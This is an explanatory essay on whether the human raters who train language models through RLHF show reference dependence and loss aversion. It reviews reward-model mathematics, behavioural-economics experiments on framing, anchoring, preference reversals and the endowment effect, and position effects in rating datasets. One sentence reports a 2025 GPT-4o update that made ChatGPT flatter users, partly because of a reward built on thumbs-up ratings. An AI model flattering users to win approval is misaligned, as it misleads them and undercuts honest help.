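# Reference dependence and loss aversion in the human judgments that train language models

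## How are human judgments used in training, and what could a rater's reference point be?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. A developer has a model write some answers, asks people which ones they like, and then adjusts the model to write more answers like those. The method is useful where there is no answer key. Nobody can write a formula for a kind tone or a clear explanation, but most people can say which of two explanations is clearer. The people who judge the answers, whether paid workers or chatbot users, are called raters, and the answers they judge for a single prompt are called candidates.

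Prospect theory, the best-known theory of choice in behavioural economics, gives some reason to look closely at these judgments. According to the theory, people value an outcome by its distance from a reference point, not by its level alone (reference dependence), and they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). The standard mathematics of RLHF has no term for either. To find out whether that matters, we need to know first what a rater's reference point could be, and then how raters actually judge.

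### Three kinds of judgment

In training, developers most often use judgments in which a rater sees two or more candidates for the same prompt and picks the better one or ranks them all. Lambert shows two versions of this task in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers collect such data. An early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let the rater declare a tie. The 8-point scale from early work on Anthropic's model Claude had no middle, so the rater had to lean one way.

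A rater can approve or disapprove of a single answer with one click, usually on a thumbs up or thumbs down. A rater can also give a single answer a numerical score, which requires judging how good it is. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) evaluated InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, by asking raters for an overall score from 1 to 7.

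A single product can use several kinds of human feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained raters ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were and answered fixed questions about faults. Separate models learned to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

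*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for having raters compare answers rather than score them. Ranking N answers yields N(N − 1)/2 pairs to learn from, while scoring them yields only N scores. Ranking also probably takes less effort than finding an exact number for each answer, and people are likely to do it more consistently. The last reason concerns reference points. In a comparison, the worse answer gives the rater a "baseline", while someone who scores a lone answer has only the written guidelines to go by.

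Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can still greatly affect how a model behaves. In 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI said one contributing factor was an added reward signal based partly on these ratings.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the second response. For training, the developer needs only the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice. These don't include the rater's reason, so nobody can tell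 from this one record whether the rater chose the second response for the correct name or for the polite caveat.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine candidates at a time, so one ranking of nine gave 36 such records. The developer uses them to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

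P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring candidate a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought this approach to modern deep learning, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

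Training then minimises a preference loss. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred candidate 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training corrects the scores more strongly in the second case. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the loss, so, as Liu and colleagues note, only differences between scores are meaningful.

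In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the developer subtracts a penalty:

maximise: average of r − β × (distance of the policy from the reference model)

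The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from it. It is unrelated to a rater's reference point. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then ran this last step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, so any tendency it learned from them carries over to answers that no rater saw.

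Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the judgments directly, and a few of those build prospect theory into the loss.

### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one fixed score, and that when a rater prefers the lower-scored answer, the deviation is random. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the first assumption is strong because it requires a person to always give the same answer the same score, and it averages out differences between people.

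The plain formula implies that raters almost never err when one option is far better. People do make such mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They also let raters call two options equal or say that they could not compare them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the formula as a workable approximation and does not claim that human values really are single numbers. Raters will depart from it in many ways. Developers should worry about departures that all go in the same direction, which reference dependence could produce.

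### The value function of prospect theory

Write x for the distance between an outcome and the reference point. Prospect theory then gives the outcome this value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)
v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss (x < 0)

The exponent α sets the curvature. When it is below 1, each further step away from the reference point counts for less than the one before. The coefficient λ sets the strength of loss aversion, and λ = 1 means there is none.

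The usual estimates of α and λ come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and certain sums of money over three one-hour sessions. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With those values, a gain of 10 is worth 10^0.88 ≈ 7.6, and a loss of 10 is worth −2.25 × 7.6 ≈ −17.1. A gain of 20 is worth about 14.0, a little less than twice the value of a gain of 10. The raw choices are consistent with these values. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the students typically wanted an equal chance of winning about $202.

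These are medians from a small group choosing between money gambles for a flat fee, and researchers still argue about how widely loss aversion holds. A chatbot's answer also has no price in dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that raters place answers on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer worth 60 is a gain of 10 to a rater who expected 50 and a loss of 10 to one who expected 70. Under these medians, the same answer has a value of 7.6 to the first rater and −17.1 to the second.

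The effect on the data depends on the kind of judgment. A thumbs-up could become a thumbs-down, and a score could drop by several points. A choice between two candidates is more stable. If the candidates are worth 60 and 70, their values are 7.6 and 14.0 from a reference point of 50, and about −31.4 and −17.1 from a reference point of 80. The better candidate has the higher value both times, because v always rises with quality, but the gap grows from 6.4 to 14.3, which would make the choice more lopsided.

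That protection fails when answers have several qualities and the rater weighs each one separately. Suppose candidate B is 10 points more accurate than candidate A but also 10 points more long-winded. If A is the reference point, switching to B gains 7.6 for accuracy and loses 17.1 for long-windedness, a net of −9.5, so a loss-averse rater would prefer A. The same rater would prefer B if B were the reference point, because switching to A would then gain 7.6 for brevity and lose 17.1 for accuracy.

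### What a rater might measure an answer against

In the gambling experiments, the reference point is fairly obviously the money a person has before the bet. A rater has no such natural reference point, but at least four things could serve as one.

One possible reference point is the other candidate response, which is on the screen and answers the same prompt. This is the baseline that Chaudhari and colleagues have in mind. A rater who reads the left-hand response first may well judge the right-hand one against it.

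The previous answer in the conversation could also set the reference point. Meta's raters see the conversation so far, or chat with the character themselves and judge its reply after every turn. A decent reply might disappoint a rater who has just read a brilliant one. In this case the reward model could learn the effect, because Nie and colleagues give it the conversation history along with the reply. It could then score the same reply differently in different conversations without violating the Bradley-Terry formula.

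Earlier items in a rater's work queue could also shift the reference point, since a run of terrible items could make a mediocre one look good. In the 2017 experiments, paid contractors compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, judging several hundred to several thousand pairs per task at three to five seconds each. The items in a queue are unrelated, so the reward model can't infer the earlier ones from the current one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that records of what a rater saw earlier are usually unavailable, which leaves the reward model with no information about why a judgment was higher or lower.

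Lastly, raters bring expectations from past use. Someone who has talked to good chatbots for two years probably expects more than a newcomer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, come closest to this idea. They treat the reference point as the reward a person expects, and suppose that people judge an answer in relation to all the answers the model might have given. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a related idea, that people often compare what happened with plausible alternatives.

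All of this is inferred from how the work is set up and from some modelling choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed their reference point and did not measure it in raters. Raters could also use several reference points at once. Experiments could separate these to some extent. Swapping the candidates on the screen should change judgments if raters measure one candidate against the other, and reshuffling the queue should change them if raters measure against earlier items.

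### Random noise and systematic shifts

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If their disagreement is random, it averages out over many judgments. When two candidates are equally good and each rater effectively picks one at random, the share of judgments favoring one candidate will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points with 100 judgments, but by only about half a point with 10,000.

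Careless answers are nearly as harmless. If 10% of judgments are coin flips, a candidate that should win 90% of the time wins 86%. The reward margin is too small unless the developer corrects for them, but the right candidate still gets the higher reward.

More data measures a systematic shift more precisely but does not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with invented figures. Suppose a fifth of all judgments come from raters in some condition that raises one candidate's chance of winning by 15 points. The average moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%. The reward model fits this with a score difference of about 0.12. In the idealised version of the policy step, the odds of writing the favoured answer then grow by a factor of e^(0.12/β). With β at 0.1 (a value picked here for illustration), that factor is about 3.3. The paper proposes a hypothesis about raters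 under strain and has no rater data to support it.

Checking how often raters agree will not catch a shift that they share. If everyone leans towards the left-hand candidate, agreement goes up.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it is reasonable to treat disagreement as random error when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views before anyone asks, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many plain quality comparisons meet these conditions. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, raters may instead form a constructed preference, which they put together while answering, based on whatever stands out in the question. A person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible. Training on these choices is harder to defend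 when they vary with surface wording or the order of presentation.

Four kinds of shift come up again and again in research on judgment. The examples involving raters are made up to show the idea.

- An anchor is a number or suggestion that a person sees before judging and that pulls the judgment towards itself. A rater sees that a colleague gave an answer 6 out of 7, and gives it a 6 where they would otherwise have given a 4.
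- A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from wording alone, with the content held the same. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic case: people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of 10% mortality.
- A position effect comes from the place a candidate occupies on the screen or in the list. A rater picks the left-hand candidate, and picks the left-hand one again after the two have swapped sides.
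- A sequence effect comes from what the rater saw or judged earlier. An average answer gets a 5 after three poor ones and a 3 after three excellent ones.

A reference point could explain some of these effects, most plausibly the sequence effect, but tiredness or boredom could also change how someone rates late in a session. Reference points are easy to confuse with anchors, but a high anchor pulls a score up towards it, while a high reference point lowers the score by making the same answer look like a loss.

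## What does behavioural economics show about asking people what they prefer?

Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists have found several ways in which the preferences people express depend on how they are asked. These findings contradict the traditional assumption in economics that people have their preferences before anyone asks. If they did, the method of asking shouldn't matter much. Someone who likes A more than B should pick A, pay more for A and score A higher, whether or not B is in view and however the question describes the two. The experiments mostly tested students, using gambles, coffee mugs and other small goods. None of the classic experiments involved rating a chatbot's answers, so applying their results to raters is an inference.

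### Wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

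Prospect theory explains the switch by a change of reference point. People tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains when they read "saved", but start from zero deaths and count losses when they read "die". The switch then comes from the curvature of the value function. Loss aversion plays no part, because its coefficient, λ, multiplies both options in the version about deaths and cancels. With the usual exponent of 0.88, and taking the probabilities at face value, a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is worth only 0.88 times as much as saving 200 for sure, so the sure option looks better. A two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs only 0.95 times as much as 400 certain deaths, so here the gamble looks slightly better.

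The effect is real but probably smaller than it first looked. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem in 36 samples and found an effect a little over half the original size. Researchers also dispute whether the two versions have the same content. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and found that adding the word "exactly" removed the effect. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) cleared up the ambiguity in a different way and still found the effect. The dispute matters a lot for judging whether people are irrational, but less for writing instructions for raters, because the wording changes people's answers whichever side is right.

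### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) kept the wording fixed and changed the kind of answer they asked for. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. First, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one.

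The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they picked the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled people who have one true ranking but make random slips, and no rate of slips fitted the data. The closest version predicts equally many reversals in both directions, but 42.5% of all responses were reversals towards the long shot and 3.1% towards the safe bet. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences when they reversed and when they didn't. The asymmetry was smaller, 27% against 13%, when another group named buying prices instead of selling prices.

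In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. In 32% of responses, they still chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while the opposite reversal made up 5%. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of them and tried to talk them out of these reversals. Six gave way easily. Three gave way only after the experimenter explained how someone could take their points by repeatedly selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back at their lower price. Two never gave way. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, the student had picked the safe bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550, so each round of this trade would have lost him 150 points.

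Their explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number. The result has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among the customers of a Las Vegas casino. Grether and Plott (1979), two economists who set out to discredit it by using better incentives, found it too.

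One student in the real-money experiment said his view of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

### Together or alone

Seeing options side by side affects how people value them, even when the scale stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay.

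Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for B and $19 for A, according to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B. The difference between the two groups who saw only one was weak on its own (p = .1), but the reversal between the two ways of asking was very clear (p < .001).

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A person who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it by its cover. Someone who sees both can compare the number of entries, and that difference can outweigh the cover.

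This idea makes testable predictions. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a study of two CD changers. One had better sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Students who judged both together put a higher price on the changer with better sound ($228 against $204), but those who judged only one put a lower price on it ($212 against $256). Hsee then told other students that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. This had roughly the same effect as showing them a second product, and the reversal disappeared. The changer with better sound got the higher price whether judged together ($222 against $186) or alone ($222 against $177).

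Another experiment in the same article may be the most useful for thinking about raters, because it used a plain rating scale and involved no money. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw one applicant with one score on an unfamiliar exam. The score and what the students knew about the exam both varied.

| What students knew | Applicant scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
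|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the range of scores | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The ratings barely change when raters have no information. When the experimenter gives them the average as an explicit reference point, the ratings jump between 1,200 and 1,300 and are nearly flat below and above that range, which is reference dependence.

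When people see two options together, each can serve as the reference point for the other. In *Weighing the Options*, a Chicago Booth article about this research, Hsee says that a person who sees a single house compares it with a friend's house or an average one, but a person who sees two compares them with each other.

People judging options separately can even prefer one that is plainly worse. In experiments by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than others valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. In *“Less Is Better” in Separate Evaluations Versus “More Is Better” in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their close replication of Hsee's paper as mostly successful.

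### Arbitrary anchors, orderly prices

Although lone judgments are so loose, people's answers often look orderly, which makes the problem harder to see. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase.

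Students whose social security numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. The amounts they offered were therefore partly arbitrary, but the order in which they ranked the products was not, since over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a better wine above an ordinary one.

Because people might not know what a keyboard costs, the later experiments paid them to listen to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second scream. Before naming their own prices, some said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, in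 an almost perfectly regular way. The gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

When people could see each other's bids, the bids within each group converged, but towards that group's own arbitrary level. When people met three anchors in a row, each with a different noise, the first anchor had a stronger effect than the latest. Ariely and colleagues infer that people choose a first value more or less arbitrarily and then keep their later answers consistent with it.

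The size of the effect is less certain than it seems from these numbers. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found much weaker anchoring. Even a small effect would show that sensible, consistent answers don't prove that a stable valuation produced them. In the original data, the anchor changed how much money people wanted for listening to the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it relative to things like missing a bus or having a blood test.

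### Preferences that form during the question

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, explained such results by proposing that people construct their preferences when asked. On this view, people answer from values, memories and rules of thumb, not from a complete ranking of all the things they might have to judge. The question affects which values, memories and rules they use. A request for a price draws attention to dollar amounts. A dictionary judged on its own draws attention to its cover. An anchor supplies a number where the person had only a vague range.

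The account still allows for people to have some preferences before they are asked. Someone who has drunk coffee for 30 years doesn't need to work out whether they like it. Construction should matter most when the thing is unfamiliar, when its good and bad points are hard to trade off, or when the person has never had to decide. People also sometimes answer without having any view to build on. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's 1964 study of political opinion, in which many people gave close to random answers when asked the same question again months later. They suggest four signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person does.

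Plott (1996) proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their answers reveal them. On this view, early mistakes reflect the unfamiliarity of the task more than people's preferences. Plott's view, unlike the other, implies that different ways of asking should produce more similar answers as people learn.

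The evidence is split. In the noise experiments, nine rounds with real payments brought no convergence, and the students with the roulette wheel kept reversing their preferences after careful training. But research on ownership shows that experienced traders sometimes behave as standard theory predicts. Slovic's account is also so flexible that it can explain almost any shift after the fact. It is most convincing when someone predicts which feature will gain weight, as Hsee did with the CD changers.

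### Mugs and the price of giving something up

The experiments described so far show that preferences depend on the question, but they provide little evidence about loss aversion. The classic evidence for it outside gambling comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave Cornell mugs, which sold for $6 at the bookstore, to every other student in a class of 44. The owners then gave the prices at which they would sell, and the other students gave the prices at which they would buy.

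The mugs were given out at random, so the two groups should have valued them about equally. About half of the 22 mugs should then have gone to people who valued them less than the typical participant did, and those 11 or so should have been sold. Over four rounds, participants made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75.

The experimenters had first run the same market with tokens that they would redeem for a fixed sum. Students made 12, 11 and 10 trades, where theory predicted 11 each time. Because the same people traded almost exactly as predicted under the same rules, confusion about the procedure or a habit of hard bargaining is unlikely to explain the results with mugs. In another experiment, the price was random, so nobody had a reason to bluff, yet only six trades took place where 14.5 were expected.

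Two further experiments added a third group, the choosers, who didn't own a mug and could pick either a mug or cash at each price. Choosers and owners faced the same outcomes, since both would go home with either a mug or money. But in the first experiment, the median owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the median chooser switched to cash at $3.12. In the second, the figures were $7.00 and $3.50.

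These prices give a rough estimate of λ. Suppose gaining a mug feels as good as gaining m dollars. A chooser should then take the cash once it exceeds m, and an owner who counts the mug as a loss should ask for at least λ × m. Dividing the owners' price by the choosers' gives about 2.3 in one experiment and 2.0 in the other, close to the values from gambles. But buyers offered $2.87 and $2.00, so in the first experiment they hardly seem to have counted the money they spent as a loss. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the effect is mainly a reluctance to sell.

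The same article reports an earlier experiment by Knetsch that did not involve prices. In a class that had received mugs, 89% kept the mug when offered a chocolate bar in exchange. In a class that had received chocolate, 10% traded it for a mug. Among students who had received neither, 56% chose the mug.

### How well has loss aversion held up?

Evidence for loss aversion holds up fairly well when averaged over many studies. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean loss aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. That interval describes the average, not the spread between people, so λ may not be near 2 for a particular group doing a particular task.

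Other collections give lower numbers. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) found a λ of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, in 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found 1.31 in 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses. All of these are above 1, but a person with a λ of 1.3 is much less loss averse than one with a λ of 2.

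*Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) tested items from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on 4,098 people in 19 countries. 94% of the items replicated, though often with smaller effects, which is strong evidence for much of prospect theory. People sometimes cite the study as proof of loss aversion, but its items mostly concern how people treat certainty, small probabilities and the switch from gains to losses, and they don't yield an estimate of λ.

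Critics dispute both the size of the effect and its explanation. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2018) argue that the evidence doesn't support a general rule that losses outweigh gains. They say many of the famous cases mix loss with inaction. A mug owner who keeps the mug avoids a loss but also does nothing, and people often do nothing when they have no strong reason to act. In their view, losses sometimes weigh more than gains, sometimes less, and sometimes the same.

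Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the range of gains and losses in a set of gambles. With gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, a common design, people looked loss-averse. The effect vanished when the ranges were equal and reversed when the range of losses was larger. A $15 loss probably looks large when the worst possible loss is $20 and modest when it is $40. If so, some of the loss aversion (λ) that researchers have measured comes from the range of amounts in the gambles.

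In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, a reply to the critics, Mrkva and colleagues (2020) found loss aversion in both risky and riskless choices across five samples totalling 17,720 people. It was weaker among people who knew more about the thing in question and stronger among older people. Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis also counts against the idea that loss aversion appears only in special designs, since few of the study characteristics they recorded were strongly related to the size of λ. Neither paper shows that λ is a constant, and neither group of researchers claims that it is.

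Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, suspected that the gap for mugs arose because people misunderstood how the experiments set prices. They first reproduced the gap with a procedure like the original one. When they explained the pricing rule at length, ran paid practice rounds and kept the answers anonymous, the gap disappeared. The token markets are partial evidence against this explanation, since students who misunderstood the rules should have traded tokens badly too. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the new procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but found one for lottery tickets in the same sessions. Plott and Zeiler replied that those lotteries were training rounds and couldn't be used as a test. At the least, the gap depends on procedure in ways you wouldn't expect if it were simply a matter of ownership.

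*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) reports an experiment with professional dealers and ordinary visitors at a sports-card show. Each person was given one of two collectibles of similar value and offered a swap for the other. About half should have accepted if being given an item did not affect preferences. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors accepted, compared with a little under half of the dealers. Visitors who traded often behaved like the dealers.

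Even before List ran his experiment, Kahneman and colleagues didn't expect an endowment effect for goods that people hold to resell, because a shopkeeper doesn't feel the sale of a pair of shoes as a loss. But List (2004) later found that experienced card traders were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, which they don't deal in. Resale explains this less well, and it looks more like a general habit of thinking about trades.

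Like most specialists, I cautiously conclude that people weigh losses more than gains in many choices about money and possessions, by a factor somewhere between 1.3 and 2 on average, with a lot of variation by person and set-up.

### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed an explanation for the dealers' behaviour. They suggested that people measure outcomes against what they recently expected rather than what they own. A dealer expects to part with things, so a swap is not a loss, but a student who has just received a mug expects to take it home, so giving it up is.

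In a simplified form of their model, an outcome x has the total value

x + (x − r) if x is at or above the expectation r
x − λ(r − x) if x is below it

The first term is the ordinary value of the outcome and the second is the feeling of gain or loss. If a person isn't sure what to expect, the model compares x with every outcome they thought possible and weights each comparison by its probability. Suppose someone thinks an answer is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70 points, and it turns out to be worth 60. That is a gain of 10 against one expectation and a loss of 10 against the other, so with λ = 2 the gain-loss part is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −5. An outcome equal to the average expectation is therefore slightly disappointing, and it is more disappointing when the expectations are further apart.

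The proposal that expectations set the reference point is attractive because it replaces a free choice of reference point with something an experimenter can manipulate. Tests have given mixed results. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people an item and told them how likely they were to get a chance to exchange it. Those with a low chance, who should have expected to keep the item, were less willing to exchange it when the chance came. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, found that changing expectations alone was not enough to produce the effect. Expectations remain a plausible reference point, but nobody has shown that they are the only one or usually the main one.

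### What carries over to raters

The work on joint and separate evaluation applies most directly, because raters do both. A rater who compares two candidates is like the student who saw both dictionaries, and a user who clicks a thumbs-up is like the student who saw only one. Tone, formatting and length are probably easy to judge alone, while completeness and depth are harder to judge without a second answer that shows what is missing. If so, thumbs-up data would reflect surface qualities more than comparison data does. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test. Raters who score a queue of single answers fall in between, because people who judge options one at a time may remember the earlier ones, as Hsee and colleagues point out.

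Comparison is not always the better method. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people choose with several options in view but then live with only one, and so give too much weight to differences they won't notice later. Chatbot users normally see one answer, so a rater comparing two may reward a slightly longer list of tips when no user would have missed the extra ones. The only replication on record, by Anvari and colleagues (2021), had mixed results overall, though it reproduced the first of the two experiments it repeated.

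The results on scales need more care because Ghafouri and colleagues describe preference reversal as picking A and then rating B higher, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals between choices and prices in money. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work, ratings of attractiveness followed the same pattern as choices. Raters don't price answers, so dollar amounts don't influence their judgments. Still, people can weigh qualities differently when the response format changes, so a developer who mixes comparisons with scores can't assume that both measure the same thing.

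Anchoring is a reason to trust the order of a rater's scores more than their level. It also makes consistency, a common quality check, less informative, because a rater who gives consistent scores all day may only be keeping to an arbitrary first score. Framing applies to rating most obviously, since every rater works from written instructions and their wording can affect the scores.

There is the least reason to apply the λ from gambles to raters, who have nothing to give up and don't lose money when an answer is bad. In pilot experiments, Kahneman and colleagues noticed that even a right to receive a mug later seemed to produce a weaker endowment effect than holding the mug. Ratings may also differ from choices. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, note that when people rate how gains and losses feel, the evidence for loss aversion is mixed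 and weaker than in their choices. A user who asks a chatbot to edit their essay and sees a favourite sentence disappear probably comes closest to losing something they own.

Reference dependence is more likely than loss aversion to transfer to the human judgments that train language models. The students who rated the foreign applicant didn't own anything or stand to lose anything, yet the average exam score alone was enough to split their ratings into two groups.

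## Does the order of the candidates change which one raters prefer?

The order of the candidates seems to affect human raters only slightly, but it often has a large effect on the language models used in their place. Loss aversion should make raters stick with the first answer if they use it as their reference point.

### Human raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for training reward models. Raters saw a prompt and two responses, scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, and then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses but couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the overall preference is the rounded average of the three most similar judgments.

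Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Most of the difference came from weak preferences. Raters judged the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The answer that raters read last may make a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, giving raters good reason to prefer them. The second response got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, as you'd expect if the second responses were better. But raters saw both responses when scoring them, so position could have affected the scores too.

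Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *PRISM-X* by shuffling the models' positions. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person did four rounds, each on a different subject: any topic they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they talked to four models side by side for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them.

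Positions were random, so if position had no effect, each slot should be ranked best in about 25% of rounds. People ranked slot A best in 24.1%, B in 23.2%, C in 24.1% and D in 28.6%. The odds ratio for D against A was 1.19, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.34, while B and C did not differ detectably from A. Kirk and colleagues call this a mild rightward bias and suggest that it comes from how readers of left-to-right languages spread their attention over a screen. People also chose which model to talk to first, so D may have benefited because they finished that conversation last.

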